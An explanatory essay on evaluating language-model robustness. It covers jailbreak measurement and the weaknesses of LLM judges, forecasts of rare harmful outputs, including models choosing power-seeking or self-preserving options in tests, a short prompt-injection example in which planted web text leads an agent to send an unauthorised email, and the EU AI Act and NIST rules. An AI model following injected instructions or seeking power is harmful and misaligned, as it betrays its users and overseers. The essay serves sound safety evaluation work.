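Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why attacks on language models are less restricted than attacks on image classifiers. The correct answer for an image depends on the image. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so researchers require the altered image to stay close to the original. A language model should never produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so the attacker can use any text of any length and has no original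 to stay close to. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also retrain it. Researchers normally rule this out for image classifiers, because retraining one to make mistakes would be trivial.

The missing label causes as much trouble, because somebody has to decide whether a response is harmful. Even people find this hard if they lack the expertise to tell whether dangerous instructions would work, so researchers often use a second language model as the judge. Many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. A judge can also be vulnerable to attack. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful responses that the judge misses.

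Finding the worst case is also harder for language models than for image models. Text changes by whole words or symbols, so the gradient is a much poorer guide than it is for pixels. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Researchers also lack a standard way to search for attacks on language models that would provide reasonably good evidence of safety if it found none.

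An average refusal rate avoids these difficulties because it doesn't account for an attacker. Suppose two models both refuse 99% of the time on a test of 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 1% chance of complying each time someone makes any of the requests. Model B always complies with one request and always refuses the other 99.

| What the user does | Success against model A | Success against model B |
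|---|---|---|
| Makes one request, chosen at random, once | 1% | 1% |
| Makes one request, chosen at random, 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Makes each of the 100 requests once | 63% | 100% |

The refusal rate is the same for both models, but it describes only the first row. An attacker who rewords a request has also left the test set, and the refusal rate then gives no guarantee at all. (A refusal rate also needs an average on harmless requests next to it, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score and is useless.)

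Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think most of this progress is in the average case and the worst case has barely improved. Their evidence is that most models still produce harmful outputs under attack. This shows that the problem remains, but it is hard to establish how little the worst case has improved if nobody can measure it reliably.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs instead of getting every input right. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that each seem harmless. Another objection is that layers of filters and monitoring can make failures rare enough. They agree that such layers protect users, but point out that outsiders can't properly test a complex system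 when its workings are secret and it may change without notice.

For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with exact rules, like the norm ball used for images. For example, a researcher could limit the attacker to adding a prefix of fixed length. Some real threats already have a clear measure of success. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Researchers can check directly whether the agent then took a forbidden action, such as sending an unauthorised email, but the set of possible inputs is still unlimited.

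### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Even when nobody is searching for errors, a deployed model may make some that testing missed, because its developer may test a few thousand queries before releasing it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of failures at the larger scale, even when the test produces none.

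Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal many times and a harmful response once. The elicitation probability of a query x, written p(x), is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even if every response in a test is harmless, one query may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and another one in a billion, a difference that counting failures would not reveal.

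Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n future queries.

- Worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among them.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p(x) is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, a million queries have a 63% chance of eliciting at least one (see the earlier table).

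Let Q(n) be the probability level that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) often rises in a straight line with log n. The developer fits this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger n.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-ten logarithm of the probability has then gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has shrunk by a third. On the fitted line, the magnitude shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

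| Number of queries, n | Level exceeded by one query in n |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Only the first two rows come from the test. The rest are forecasts, and the developer would learn from them that, among a million users, someone is likely to send a query that works about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, with queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many responses. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates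 because they give the developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest.

They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, given various instructions from the company deploying it. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

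These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. The method therefore suits ordinary use and attackers whose queries resemble those in the test, but it can't replace a search for the worst case.

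Such a search also cannot replace the forecast. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser may find a failure so rare that it would never come up in practice, or miss a common one by searching the wrong kind of input. A developer who expects both ordinary users and attackers needs both tests.

### How rules draw the line

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate requirements for faults and attacks. It covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. One paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, for example through backup systems. The next covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change what a system does by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against tampering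 with training data and against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for either duty and doesn't prescribe a perturbation set. A developer could address the first duty with tests on data from new places and equipment, and the second with attacks under a stated threat model. Good results for one duty wouldn't establish compliance with the other.

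These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences that includes only failures somebody causes on purpose. According to a summary by the OECD (2026), the taxonomy covers the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three match the threat model of Biggio and Roli. The taxonomy applies to generative models as well as classifiers, and is meant to give developers and regulators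 a common vocabulary. It can help a developer state a threat model, but it doesn't set a level of robustness for the system to reach.

Over-optimisation of a reward model doesn't fit neatly into either framework. It involves no unauthorised third party, so the duty in Article 15 to resist attacks doesn't seem to cover it. The duty to withstand errors and faults probably does. But a developer who met that duty by measuring average performance on realistic data would miss the problem, because the errors become common only once an optimiser selects for high scores.
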